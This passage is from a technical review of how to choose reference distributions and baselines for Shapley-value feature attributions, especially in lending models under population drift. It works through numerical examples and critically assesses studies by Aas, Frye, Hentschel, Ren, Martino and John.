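Aas and colleagues measured accuracy on simulated data for which they could compute the true conditional Shapley values. In their hardest test, ten features had skewed distributions with many extreme values, and the model was a set of boosted trees trained on 2,000 rows.

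| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Interventional (no dependence) | 1.182 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Nearest neighbors, bandwidth 0.1 | 0.307 |
| Nearest neighbors for up to three present features, Gaussian otherwise | 0.199 |

The error in the first row mostly reflects the difference between the two value functions, so it wouldn't concern someone who wanted interventional attributions. The combined method does best because close matches are common when few features are present and scarce when many are. Aas and colleagues chose the cutoff of three features by an ad hoc procedure.

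In their three-feature tests, the Gaussian method was generally best on Gaussian data, and the nearest-neighbor method was best when the data formed two separate clusters. A shift in the data can therefore change which method is best. If a lender expands into a region with a very different population, even a newly fitted Gaussian model may be a poor reference.

### Generative models and surrogates

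Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, use neural networks, which can learn more complicated kinds of dependence. Their first method is a generative model, which produces artificial rows. An encoder $q$ turns a complete row $x$ into a short code $z$, and a decoder $p$ turns the code back into a row. A second encoder, $r$, has to produce a similar code from the present features alone. Training maximizes

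$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\bigl[\log p(x\mid z)\bigr]-D_{KL}\bigl(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z\mid x_S)\bigr),$$

along with a term that keeps the codes close to a standard distribution. The first part is higher when the decoder reconstructs rows well. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalizes the second encoder when its codes differ from those of the first. To fill in an applicant's debt, the software encodes the features that are present, draws a code and decodes it.

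Their second method trains a surrogate, $g(x_S)$, to estimate the value function directly. During training, the software hides a random subset of each row's features and minimizes the average of $(f(x)-g(x_S))^2$. The surrogate that minimizes this error returns the average prediction among rows with the same $x_S$, which is the conditional value function.

The same squared error can be used to score any of these methods, but its minimum is above zero because the present features don't fully determine the prediction. On survey data with ten yes-or-no questions about drug use, Frye and colleagues could estimate the conditional averages from respondents who gave matching answers, which gave a minimum error of 0.0436. Subtracting this minimum from a method's error leaves the mean squared error in its estimate of $v(S)$.

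| Method | Squared error | Error above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.0634 | 0.0198 |
| Generative model | 0.0536 | 0.0100 |
| Surrogate | 0.0441 | 0.0005 |

The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many model runs for the same precision. But it is trained on one model's predictions, so a lender who retrains the model has to retrain the surrogate too. The generative model depends only on the data and works with any model that uses the same features.

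Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, also test separate regressions for every subset of features. That means 1,022 regressions for 10 features and 65,534 for 16. A single surrogate avoids this, but their version repeats each row for every subset, so 1,000 rows with eight features become 254,000 training rows. They find that regression methods are slow to train but then explain predictions quickly, while methods that draw values for the absent features are quick to train but slow to explain. Drift requires repeated training, so a surrogate saves time only if the lender explains many applicants between updates. *shapr* (2025) describes software that offers both kinds of method.

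TabPFN is a network already trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. Given example rows and their outputs, it predicts the outputs for new rows without further training. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* applies it to one subset of features at a time. On eight Gaussian features with known Shapley values, TabPFN was more accurate than the other regression methods but less accurate than methods that assumed a Gaussian or similar distribution. On a real dataset of abalone measurements, its error score was 3.3% lower than the best earlier method's, and it took about 4 minutes instead of 12 hours, though on different hardware.

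### Rules from the database

*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses exact rules instead of an estimated distribution. In its loan example, each age belongs to one life stage. Ordinary SHAP can combine an applicant's age of 35 with the life stage "older" from a stored row, an impossible combination. RelShap changes the life stage to "middle" and takes the remaining values from the stored row.

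The software gets its rules from the structure of the database, from the query that built the table, and from the data. In the data, it looks for cases where one or two features always determine the value of another. This search has no training objective, since it only checks whether such a rule holds in every row. Finding the rules took at most 12 seconds for seven of nine datasets, and 99 and 483 seconds for the other two.

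To test the method, Lee and colleagues built a model that returns 1 for anyone over 50 and 0 otherwise. If a row breaks the age rule, the model also adds an arbitrary amount that depends on the life stage. Real rows never break the rule, so their predictions depend only on age. Ordinary SHAP broke the rule in 31.8% of the feature subsets it evaluated, compared with 4.8% for the conditional method of Aas and colleagues, 5.1% for a method that stays close to an estimate of where the data lie, and zero for RelShap. RelShap consistently gave age the larger attribution, while the other methods sometimes ranked life stage higher.

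The rule-breaking rates show real errors, but the rankings are a poor test of conditional attributions. If everyone in the "older" group is over 50, an applicant's life stage determines the prediction just as their exact age does. A perfect conditional method would then give both features the same attribution, and tiny errors would decide which ranked first.

Rules that are true by definition stay true when the population shifts, which is an advantage over a fitted correlation, but rules found in the data may stop holding. If every customer of one branch has so far taken out the same type of loan, the software may treat this as a rule until a customer breaks it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that false rules from small datasets would carry over into the explanations. RelShap also doesn't capture looser relations, such as the one between income and debt. By default it fills in these features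 the same way the interventional function does, so a lender still has to refresh the stored rows.

An optional mode traces each row back to the original records. In the loan example, only one applicant is 35, so fixing the age at 35 also fills in that person's employment status and total transactions. Age alone then determines the whole row, the problem Sundararajan and Najmi found with naive conditional estimates. When a second 35-year-old applies, the match is no longer unique, and the explanation can change even if the data haven't drifted.

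### Refitting and fine-tuning

What needs updating depends on whether the population or the model has changed.

| Reference | Population shifts | Only the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian or copula | Re-estimate from recent rows | Keep |
| Nearest neighbors | Replace the stored rows | Keep the rows, but recheck a bandwidth chosen for the old model |
| Generative model | Refit or fine-tune | Keep |
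| Surrogate | Refit or fine-tune | Refit or fine-tune |
| TabPFN | Supply recent rows as context | Run the new model on the context rows |
| RelShap | Recheck rules found in the data and replace the stored rows | Keep |

Refitting a Gaussian model on recent rows takes little compute, but it needs enough data. In the earlier example, the estimate of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.2 with 100 rows from the new population and about 0.07 with 1,000. If half the rows come from before the shift, the model fills in about 1.0, which is wrong for both populations.

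Fine-tuning continues training a neural network from its existing weights. It usually takes less time and data than a full refit, but the network may retain some of the old dependence or become less accurate for groups that are rare in the recent rows. Both refitting and fine-tuning use only the features or the model's own predictions, not outcomes, so the lender can update the reference before knowing which new borrowers will default.

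Aas, Olsen, Frye and their colleagues fitted and tested their references on data from the same population, as did the TabPFN paper. Their results therefore don't show how quickly a learned reference loses accuracy after a shift, or how much accuracy an update restores. A limited literature search found no study that tested either. The simulations in Aas and colleagues' paper would be easy to adapt for such a test by fitting the reference at one correlation, changing the correlation, and comparing the Shapley values estimated with the old and updated references to the true values.

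### Reweighting old rows

A lender with few recent rows can keep the old ones and change their weights. The right weight for a row is the ratio of its density in the new population to its density in the old one:

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

Suppose a background sample has 80 applicants of type A and 20 of type B, and the new population is 20% A and 80% B. Weighting each A row by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each B row by 0.8/0.2 = 4 makes the sample match the new mix. If the income attribution averages +0.20 against A rows and −0.10 against B rows, the overall attribution changes from +0.14 to −0.04. A lender who has stored the attribution against each row can calculate the new value without running the model again.

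The cost is more noise, because 20 rows now carry 80% of the weight. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{100^2}{80\times0.25^2+20\times4^2}\approx 31.$$

The 100 weighted rows give about as much precision as 31 unweighted ones, so standard errors are about 1.8 times as large. Reweighting also assumes that the applicants within each type haven't changed, and it can't represent a type that is missing from the old sample.

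With many features, the lender has to estimate the ratio, commonly by training a classifier on equal numbers of old and new rows to tell them apart. In the example, 20% of the type A rows in the pooled data would be new, so their weight is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. But a lender with enough new rows to train a good classifier can often use those rows directly as the background. Reweighting is most useful when the shift is simple, such as a change in the shares of a few known groups.

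Reweighting the old rows fails in the Gaussian example when the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Few old rows combine a high $x_1$ with a low $x_2$, but these combinations are much more common at 0.2, so the few old rows that have them get enormous weights. The variance of the weights is infinite, and collecting more old rows doesn't reliably solve the problem. The reverse shift, from 0.2 to 0.8, is manageable because 100 reweighted old rows are about as useful as 57 new ones on average.

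### Compressing the background

A large background sample makes every explanation slower, so practitioners often compress it. K-means divides the rows into clusters and replaces each cluster with its center, weighted by the number of rows in it. A center can have a combination of values that no real applicant has. Baniecki and colleagues instead use kernel thinning, which selects a subset of the real rows.

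*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* compares these methods with random sampling on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious late payments. K-means gave nearly the same explanations on every run, but they were often far from those based on the full training data. For a decision tree, the three most important features under k-means differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons. The figure was 16% for kernel thinning and 6% for random sampling. Consistent explanations are therefore not evidence that the compressed background represents the population well.

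After a shift, a lender who uses k-means can keep the old centers and reweight them by how many recent rows fall in each cluster. This is the same reweighting as in the A and B example, with clusters as the types. It fails if recent applicants don't resemble any of the old centers.

### How large a change has to be

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* measures how much attributions vary between background samples. It keeps the model and applicant fixed, draws five background samples of 100 rows each, and compares every pair of explanations. The table shows how often the most important feature differed between two runs for one type of neural network.

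| Data | Random sampling | Kernel thinning |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments (Give Me Some Credit) | 42.9% | 32.0% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| German Credit | 4.4% | 4.9% |

For the first two datasets, the software could evaluate every subset of features, so the differences should come from the background sample. German Credit has 16 features, so some of its variation comes from sampling the subsets.

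Larger samples make the top features more consistent. On the late-payment data, the top three features differed in 49% of pairs with 100 random rows and in 19% with 1,600. The attributions changed little from run to run, but many were so close together that small changes reordered them. A new top feature is therefore weak evidence of drift on these data. Even if drift always changed the top feature, seeing a change would multiply the odds of drift by only 1/0.429, or about 2.3.

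The size of the change is a better guide. An interventional attribution is an average over background rows, so the standard formula for comparing two averages applies. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the attribution across single rows. If two separate samples of $n$ rows come from the same population, their attributions will differ by less than

$$1.96\,s\sqrt{2/n}$$

about 95% of the time. In the linear loan example, $s$ is 0.4 for income, so with 100 rows in each sample the limit is 0.11, about a third of the fall in the attribution.

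For the hour of day in Merrick and Taly's bike model, two samples of 100 rows each can be used to distinguish a change in attribution from noise only if it exceeds about 36 rentals. By the earlier calculation, moving 5% of the reference rows from one cluster to another would change this attribution by 19 rentals, which is below that limit. Lowering the limit to 19 would take about 350 rows in each sample, and detecting the change four times out of five would take about 700.

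These limits apply to one attribution at a time. With ten features and independent errors, there is a 40% chance that at least one exceeds its limit without any drift, so a lender who checks them all needs a stricter threshold. The lender can also pool the old and recent rows, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split produces a change as large as the real one. This method also works for changes in the ranking.

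Measuring how much attributions vary takes more computation with a learned conditional reference, because the lender has to refit it to many resampled datasets. Gnasso derives confidence intervals for global conditional importance, but these don't cover the explanation of a single applicant. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* includes a small test on the diabetes data, in which rerunning a tree-based conditional method changed the top feature in 5.2% of pairs, against 7.1% for the interventional method with new background samples. But the conditional method used the same 313 rows each time, so the 5.2% doesn't include the variation from refitting it to new data.

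## References learned from the model's output

A rejected applicant usually wants to know what kept the application below the cutoff, and the average applicant may score far from that cutoff. Several methods therefore choose a reference based on the model's output for it. That output may be a score at the cutoff, the model's average prediction, or equal probabilities for every class. Another method trains the reference so that the model's behavior looks as simple as possible.

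A frozen model's output for a given input stays the same when the population changes. With a fixed cutoff, the total attribution for that input is therefore fixed too, but how it is split among the features often still depends on the data.

### Neutral points on a decision boundary

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, call an output neutral if the decision maker's choice depends on whether the prediction falls above or below it. They argue that the baseline should produce a neutral output. Suppose the lender approves scores above 0.70. The applicant from the earlier example, who earns 50, owes 20 and scores 0.80, is 0.10 above the cutoff, so the attributions sum to 0.10 against any neutral baseline.

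Requiring a neutral baseline doesn't determine how the attribution is divided among features, because infinitely many inputs are neutral when there is more than one continuous feature. An income of 45 with a debt of 20 scores 0.70, and so does an income of 50 with a debt of 30. The first baseline attributes the whole 0.10 difference to income, and the second attributes it all to debt.

*A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with the function $x^3-6x^2+11x-6$, which is zero at 1, 2 and 3. This example is weaker than the loan case because the function has only one feature, which always receives the whole difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline. At $x=4$, the attribution is therefore 6 with any of the three baselines.

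Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice by adding a fairness condition, intended to keep differences between the features' distributions from biasing the Shapley values. They prove that, under two assumptions, a single-layer network has a baseline that is both neutral and fair. According to Hentschel, the search relies on the assumption that each feature always moves the output in one direction, and it covers only a single line of candidates indexed by a quantile. For the loan score, the candidates would pair a high percentile of income with the matching low percentile of debt.

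Suppose income and debt are independent and follow bell curves, with means of 40 and 20 and standard deviations of 20 and 10. The neutral candidate is then an income of 44 (the 58th percentile) with a debt of 18 (the 42nd). The applicant's attributions against this baseline are +0.12 for income and −0.02 for debt.

### Counterfactual backgrounds

Counterfactual SHAP, which Albini and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a set of points near the boundary instead of one. Hentschel explains that the software generates these points separately for each case by changing the inputs so that the decision flips. As the points approach the boundary, the sum of the attributions approaches the gap between the prediction and the cutoff. Using the two neutral inputs above (45 with 20, and 50 with 30) as the background would give income and debt +0.05 each.

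Each applicant has a different background, so two applicants' attributions no longer share a reference. Hentschel objects that generating realistic points generally requires an accurate model of how all the features vary together. Such a model can go out of date, like the learned conditional references in the previous section. Retraining the classifier can also leave old counterfactuals on the wrong side of the new boundary. Kostrzewa and colleagues' method repairs these counterfactuals, but they did not study attributions computed from them.

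### Real rows with a neutral prediction

Hentschel uses only real rows, chosen because their predictions are close to a neutral value. By default this is the model's average prediction, $f_0=\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. The ideal background is the population restricted to rows with exactly this prediction:

$$Q_N=P\bigl(X\mid f(X)=f_0\bigr).$$

Few rows, if any, will match $f_0$ exactly. A kernel $K$ therefore gives each row a weight that depends on how far its prediction is from $f_0$:

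$$w_i=\frac{K\bigl((f(x_i)-f_0)/h\bigr)}{\sum_j K\bigl((f(x_j)-f_0)/h\bigr)}.$$

The bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the neighborhood. With a Gaussian kernel, a row one bandwidth away from $f_0$ gets 61% of the weight of a row at $f_0$, and a row three bandwidths away gets 1%. For the weighted rows to approach $Q_N$, the bandwidth has to shrink as the sample grows. On one schedule that Hentschel gives, ten times as much data puts about six times as many rows in the neighborhood for a model with one output, but only about twice as many for a ten-class classifier, whose output has to be neutral in nine directions at once.

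Standard SHAP software takes equally weighted rows, so Hentschel's software selects a fixed number of rows with predictions nearest $f_0$. It then slides this window up or down until the rows' average prediction is as close to $f_0$ as possible. Suppose $f_0$ is 0.60 and four rows have predictions of 0.57, 0.58, 0.59 and 0.64. The nearest three average 0.58. Sliding the window up by one row replaces 0.57 with 0.64 and raises the average to 0.603.

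For the ideal background, the adding-up property becomes

$$\sum_i\phi_i(x)=f(x)-f_0.$$

A finite sample satisfies this only approximately, and the software reports the small gap. But the full population also has an average prediction of $f_0$, so it gives the same total attribution. Using neutral rows can still change how that total is divided among the features, because each neutral row has a near-average prediction, whereas an ordinary background mixes very high and very low ones. Hentschel acknowledges that neutral rows don't make the hybrid rows that SHAP builds from two people's features any more realistic.

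### The regression and digit experiments

The regression experiment uses the model $(x_1-1)^2+x_2$ from Hentschel's earlier example, with independent standard normal features and an average prediction of 2. The table shows the attributions averaged over many rows from the same population.

| Background | Average prediction | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input | 1.00 | +1.07 | 0.00 |
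| One synthetic neutral point | 2.00 | +1.68 | −1.62 |
| 100 random rows | 2.17 | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| 100 simulated neutral rows | 2.00 | +0.60 | −0.53 |
| 101 real rows near neutral | 2.00 | +0.62 | −0.56 |

The last two backgrounds nearly agree, so the real rows did as well as simulated ones from the correct distribution. (The paper says that it explained a million rows, but their average prediction was 2.06, which is practically impossible for a random sample of that size. The comparison between backgrounds still holds, because all five explained the same rows.)

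With the full population as background, both averages would be zero. With neutral rows, the average attribution to $x_2$ is −0.56, because a row with $x_1$ near 0 reaches a prediction of 2 only when $x_2$ is near 1. A person with a typical $x_2$ therefore gets a negative attribution for it. Hentschel regards this as structure that an ordinary background averages away, but it could mislead a reader who takes the attribution as a comparison with the average person.

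The synthetic point, which the paper constructs "in the manner of" Izzo and colleagues, does worse here than it needed to. Its attributions are consistent with a point where both features equal 1.62, their 95th percentile. The same line of candidates contains a second neutral point, with both features at −0.62, which is well inside the data. Using that point would reverse the signs of the average attributions, to about −0.62 and +0.62. There are two solutions because the output falls and then rises with $x_1$, which violates the one-direction assumption. The example shows how arbitrary a single neutral point can be, but it isn't a fair test of the original method.

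The second experiment jointly explains all ten class scores of a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits in 8 × 8 images. Each score is measured relative to the average of the ten. Using one background for all ten keeps the explanations consistent, so a pixel that counts toward one digit must count against others. On a standardized scale, the distance from the neutral scores was 2.13 for a black image, 0.83 for the average image, 0.27 for 100 random images and 0.16 for 100 selected images.

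Redrawing the random images changed the attributions by about 10% of their typical size, and two draws shared about 92% of the ten most important pixels. The selected background doesn't vary between runs, but neither does a black image. The selected background is fixed only for a given dataset and model, so refreshing the sample still introduces sampling noise. Neither experiment tests whether users or auditors would learn more from the neutral background.

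### A fixed total with a moving split

As in the earlier loan example, average income rises from 40 to 55 and average debt from 20 to 25. The model, the cutoff of 0.70 and the standard deviations stay the same. The table compares three references for the applicant who earns 50 and owes 20.

| Reference | Income and debt, old data | Income and debt, recent data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | +0.20 and 0 | −0.10 and +0.05 | +0.20, then −0.05 |
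| Neutral point at matched quantiles | +0.12 and −0.02 | +0.02 and +0.08 | +0.10 both times |
| Real applicants at the cutoff | +0.11 and −0.01 | +0.04 and +0.06 | +0.10 both times |

The last row applies Hentschel's construction to the cutoff instead of the average prediction, a variant he also describes. Both cutoff references keep the total at 0.10. They reduce the change in the attribution to income but don't eliminate it, because people who score 0.70 now have higher incomes and debts than before. A check on the prediction minus the base value, such as the one in CDLEEDS, would not detect the remaining change.

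The default prediction-neutral background gives the same attributions as the first row. When a model is linear and the features are jointly Gaussian, the rows with an average prediction also have average features, so a background built around the average prediction goes out of date exactly as an ordinary one does.

A cutoff can also change while the model and the population stay the same. If the lender raises it to 0.75, the applicant's total falls to 0.05.

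### Trained baseline values

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, don't aim for a particular output. They train the baseline to remove as many of the model's interactions as possible. Their basic unit is a pattern, a set of features that has an effect only when all of them are present. The effect of pattern $S$ is

$$I_S=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T),$$

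which is the output with $S$ present minus the effects of all the smaller patterns inside it. The Shapley value divides each pattern's effect equally among its features.

The model $(x_1-2)(x_2-3)$ outputs 1 for the input $(3,4)$. With the baseline $(2,3)$, the output is 0 unless both features are present, so the only effect is that of the pair, and each feature gets ½. With the baseline $(1,1)$, the output starts at 2, and the effects are −4 for the first feature, −3 for the second and +6 for the pair. Splitting the pair's effect equally gives attributions of −1 and 0.

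Ren and colleagues call the second result incorrect. They appeal to Occam's razor and prefer the first baseline because it gives the simplest description of the function. That preference is reasonable, but each result is correct for its own baseline, as in the loan example.

Counting every pattern would take too long, since the number of possible patterns doubles with each added feature. Ren and colleagues prove that a wrong baseline breaks a large pattern into many smaller ones, so they penalize effects that appear when only a few features are present. Both of their loss functions use the change in output when a feature is added to a small set of others. The first averages the changes over sets of the same size and penalizes the magnitude of that average. The second penalizes each change separately, so positive and negative changes can't cancel. In the example, adding $x_1$ to an empty set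 changes the output by 0 with the baseline $(2,3)$ and by −4 with $(1,1)$, so both losses favor $(2,3)$. A large pattern adds little to either loss because it has no effect until all its features are present.

On 100 artificial functions with inputs of 0 or 1, training found the right baseline value for about 98% to 99% of the features, whether it started at 0, 0.5 or 1. A value counted as right if it was within 0.5 of the correct one. The correct value is usually 0 in the functions the paper lists, so starting at 1 is the hardest test. On income data, training from zeros and from feature means gave similar baselines, except for a few features with more than one good value.

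To test the attributions, Ren and colleagues built an And-Or tree for images of handwritten digits. The tree gives a high score only when a chosen set of pixels is bright together, so those pixels should share the score equally and the rest should get zero. The trained baseline gave correct values for 96.8% of pixels, compared with 93.0% for zeros, 92.9% for means and 93.4% for SHAP's background. In a second version, apparently with a different rule for choosing the pixels, the percentages were 90.87%, 90.86%, 90.86% and 90.82%, in the same order, so the advantage seems to depend on the details of the tree. All the percentages are high partly because any baseline gives exactly zero to a pixel that the tree ignores.

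On artificial sums and products, the trained baseline scored 100% and SHAP's background 81%. This test favors the trained baseline because the same simplicity rule determined the correct answers and guided the training. One worked example also appears to contain an error. It gives −0.010 as the SHAP value for the term $-4.23x_7$ when $x_7=1$. If the feature is 1 in 70% of rows, as in the paper's data, the linear formula gives −1.27.

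A single best baseline, if one exists, depends only on the model, so a shift in the population shouldn't move it. But Ren and colleagues also describe a function in which one feature has two equally good baseline values, each of which sets a different product to zero. Training sums the loss over the data rows, so a shift that makes one product larger could change which value training selects, even if the model stays frozen.

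### References in the space of probabilities

In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) object to choosing a baseline by its output. They argue that finding an input that makes a deep network produce a desired output is almost impossible. They would instead start from a black image and accept whatever the model outputs for it. Their objection applies to methods that construct the input, but not to selecting real rows near a neutral prediction, because that requires no such search.

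Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, take on this search for image classifiers. Their reference is a prediction that gives all $C$ classes the same probability, $1/C$. This is the maximum-entropy prediction, meaning that it expresses no preference between classes. The distance between two predictions $p$ and $q$ is

$$d(p,q)=2\arccos\sum_c\sqrt{p_c\,q_c},$$

and the software plots the shortest path under this distance from the image's prediction to the uniform one. For a two-class prediction of 90% and 10%, the halfway point is about 72% and 28%.

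The software then changes the image in small steps so that its predictions follow this path, and sums the gradients along the way, as integrated gradients does. Two limits on the step size keep the predictions and the pixels from changing too much at once, and a smoothing term discourages speckled changes. The attributions explain the difference between the original image and the final one, even if the final prediction is not uniform.

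The image reached often doesn't produce a uniform prediction. Without the limit on pixel changes, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform prediction was 0.15 for ResNet-18 and 2.4 for the larger ResNet-50. A divergence of 2.4 is equivalent to spreading the probability evenly over about 88 of the 1,000 classes. The limit tended to increase the mismatch. Even relative to the image reached, the ResNet-50 attributions missed the correct total by an average of 42%. These results partly support Cui and Fan's objection.

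FRInGe beat ten other methods on five of six networks when scored on how well the sizes of the attributions matched changes in the model's confidence as pixels were put back. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, compared with 0.443 for integrated gradients. On a score based only on the order of the pixels, a method that integrates along a path of blurred images did better. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that this is partly because the test blurs pixels. Removing the smoothing lowered FRInGe's scores, but every variant they compared used the uniform reference, so the tests don't show how much this reference contributes. FRInGe took 5 to 22 times as long as integrated gradients with 300 steps, or between 44 seconds and over 5 minutes per image.

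The uniform reference depends only on the number of classes, so if the model is frozen, a population shift doesn't change the explanation for a given image. This stability is less useful for a lender. If 12% of borrowers default, a prediction of 50% is a strong warning rather than "no information". Martino and Tschiatschek allow other references, but if the lender uses the current default rate, the reference will change whenever that rate does.

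### Baseline choice on fixed data

In the 2021 study of tabular data described earlier, Haug and colleagues tested four attribution methods and found that no baseline was best in every case. Uniform random values did poorly, though they had been competitive in an earlier study of images. A constant baseline did well, but the researchers had rescaled the continuous features to a mean of zero. If the constant was zero, it was also the training average, so its success isn't evidence for using zero on unscaled data.

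Haug and colleagues call a baseline static if every row gets the same one and dynamic otherwise. They classify the neutral baseline as static as long as the decision boundary doesn't shift. They didn't test the neutral baseline because it existed only for certain networks and had no open-source software.

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-18. They scored attribution maps with DiffID, which is higher when the model's confidence rises quickly as the highest-rated pixels are added and falls quickly as they are removed. Guided integrated gradients changes the path to avoid noisy gradients, and the spectral version adds an image's broad structure before its details.

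| Method | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Switching from the zero baseline to the blurred one nearly doubles the score for integrated gradients and shrinks the spectral method's lead over it from 0.189 to 0.010. Each method does best with a different baseline. Kim and colleagues use the zero baseline for both methods in their main comparison, so much of the apparent benefit of a better path could also come from a better baseline.

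A higher score doesn't show that a baseline suits the user's question, since the test only measures how adding and removing pixels changes the model's output.

### Updating after a shift or a retraining

The table shows what the lender has to update besides the attributions themselves.

| Reference | Population shifts, model frozen | Model retrained on the same population |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral point at matched quantiles | Re-estimate the quantiles and search again | Search again |
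| Counterfactual background | Keep the points, but refit any generator trained on old data | Check the points and replace those that are no longer near the boundary |
| Rows near the average prediction | Recompute the average and select recent rows | Run the new model on the stored rows, then recompute the average and reselect |
| Rows near a cutoff | Select recent rows | Run the new model on the stored rows and reselect |
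| Trained baseline values | Check whether further training changes them | Train again |
| FRInGe with a uniform reference | Keep | Compute every path again |

Selecting rows by their predictions takes little computation after a population shift, because the lender already has the model's predictions for recent applicants. Training a baseline takes more, and on one graphics card it took Ren and colleagues about an hour for 12 features and nearly four hours for a network that classifies small photographs. Starting from the old baseline might shorten the training, since different starting points usually led to similar values, but they didn't test this on a retrained model.

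Hentschel, Ren and colleagues, and Martino and Tschiatschek tested their references only on fixed data. A limited literature search found no test of the neutral baseline or Counterfactual SHAP under data shift either. The loan calculation suggests that such a test would have to track the individual attributions, because a reference at a fixed cutoff keeps their total constant by design.

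## Records of changing populations: lending and climate

A long record of loans could show whether a moving reference helps lenders, who see incomes, debts and default rates drift for years. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (John, 2025) compares ordinary SHAP with three adaptive versions on loans from 2015 to 2024. John concludes that adaptive explanations, especially those with a sliding background, are more stable and fairer. The evidence for both claims is weak, partly because many things change at once. Climate researchers have made a cleaner comparison in which only the baseline changes.

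### A simulated decade of lending

The loans appear to be simulated, because John refers to a "multi-year simulation" and "simulated recessionary conditions" and leaves real banking data to future work. The share of borrowers who default rises from about 15% in 2015 to over 23% in 2024, and unemployment jumps from roughly 5% to over 15% in 2020 and 2021.

John measures drift in numerical features with the population stability index. It sorts a feature's values into bins and compares the share of applicants in each bin in the first year, $p_b$, with the share in a later year, $q_b$:

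$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_b (q_b-p_b)\ln\frac{q_b}{p_b}.$$

By 2019 the index was about 0.16 for income and 0.017 for credit score. For a bell curve that moves without changing shape, the index is roughly the square of the shift in standard deviations, so these values correspond to shifts of about 0.4 and 0.13 standard deviations. Both index values were below 0.25, the level that John treats as meaningful drift, but they rose further in later years.

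For each test year, John trains a new model on all the earlier years with XGBoost, a software library for boosted decision trees. The models rank applicants only moderately well. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, they assign the defaulter the higher risk 63% to 66% of the time. John then averages the absolute SHAP values over a sample of that year's applicants to get one importance score per feature. In 2024 the highest scores were 0.055 for loan amount, 0.034 for debt-to-income ratio and 0.023 for credit score.

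### The three adaptive versions

The drift-weighted version adjusts each feature's SHAP values according to how far its distribution has moved. The adjusted values need not sum to the difference between the score and the sample's average. The applicant from the earlier loan example has attributions of −0.10 for income and +0.05 for debt against the recent sample, and the score is 0.05 below that sample's average. If we halve the income attribution because income has drifted, the total becomes zero, as if the applicant's score were average. John makes the adjustment to keep drifting features from distorting the explanation, which is an odd rationale. In a recession, employment status may drift because many people have lost their jobs, and the model may be right to give it more weight.

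The surrogate version trains a ridge regression, a linear model that penalizes large coefficients, to predict the SHAP values. It then corrects new attributions that stray too far from past patterns. If it uses the same regression setup for every feature, the fitted values add up to only a linear approximation of the difference between the prediction and the base value. The correction can also hide a real change in the model. For example, when a retrained model starts to rely more on income, a surrogate fitted to earlier years pulls the income attribution back toward its old level.

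The sliding-background version computes ordinary SHAP values against recent rows, such as those from the last six months. Its attributions still sum to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction on those rows, so it's the only one of the three versions that changes just the reference.

### How stable the explanations were

John compares each year's importance scores with the previous year's in three ways. Cosine similarity measures whether the scores keep the same proportions, and equals 1 when they do. Kendall's tau compares the rankings and equals 1 minus twice the share of feature pairs that changed order. Jaccard overlap is the number of features in both years' top tens divided by the number in either.

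| Measure | Fixed SHAP, year to year |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.991 to 0.998 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.758 to 0.912 |
| Jaccard overlap of the top ten | 0.818 to 1.0 |

Fixed SHAP was already very stable. An overlap of 0.818 is 9/11, so at most one feature in the top ten changed from one year to the next. The values of tau are consistent with a model of 14 features in which between 4 and 11 of the 91 feature pairs changed order each year.

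John writes that the sliding background had the highest cosine and tau scores, but shows the yearly comparison only in a graph and gives no confidence interval for the gain. The stability figures in the conclusion, a cosine of about 0.995 and a tau of about 0.89, are within the range for fixed SHAP. With 14 features, a tau of 0.89 means that five pairs of features changed order.

Even a clear gain would be hard to interpret, because the model, the applicants and the reference all change every year. The model tested in 2024 was also trained on data from 2015 to 2023 and the one before it on data from 2015 to 2022, and this overlap alone would keep their importance scores similar. John would have to explain the same applicants with the same model against both backgrounds to find out what the sliding background contributes.

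### Fairness without a change in predictions

John also reports that the demographic parity difference, the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions, fell by 0.026 on average (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.035). But this drop came after a group recalibration step that John built into the sliding-background version. That step can change who gets a positive prediction by adjusting the decision thresholds for different groups. A new SHAP background can't change predictions, because the software computes SHAP values after the model has made them.

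John points out that the recalibration left the AUC, a ranking measure, unchanged. Threshold changes never affect the AUC because it uses only the scores. The gap was also small before recalibration, at about 0.01 to 0.03 for race, so a fall of 0.026 would remove most of it. It may have been small partly because the models flagged very few applicants. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were generally below 0.07 at a cutoff of 0.5. Unless the flagged applicants defaulted less often than average, scores that low mean the models flagged fewer than 5% of applicants.

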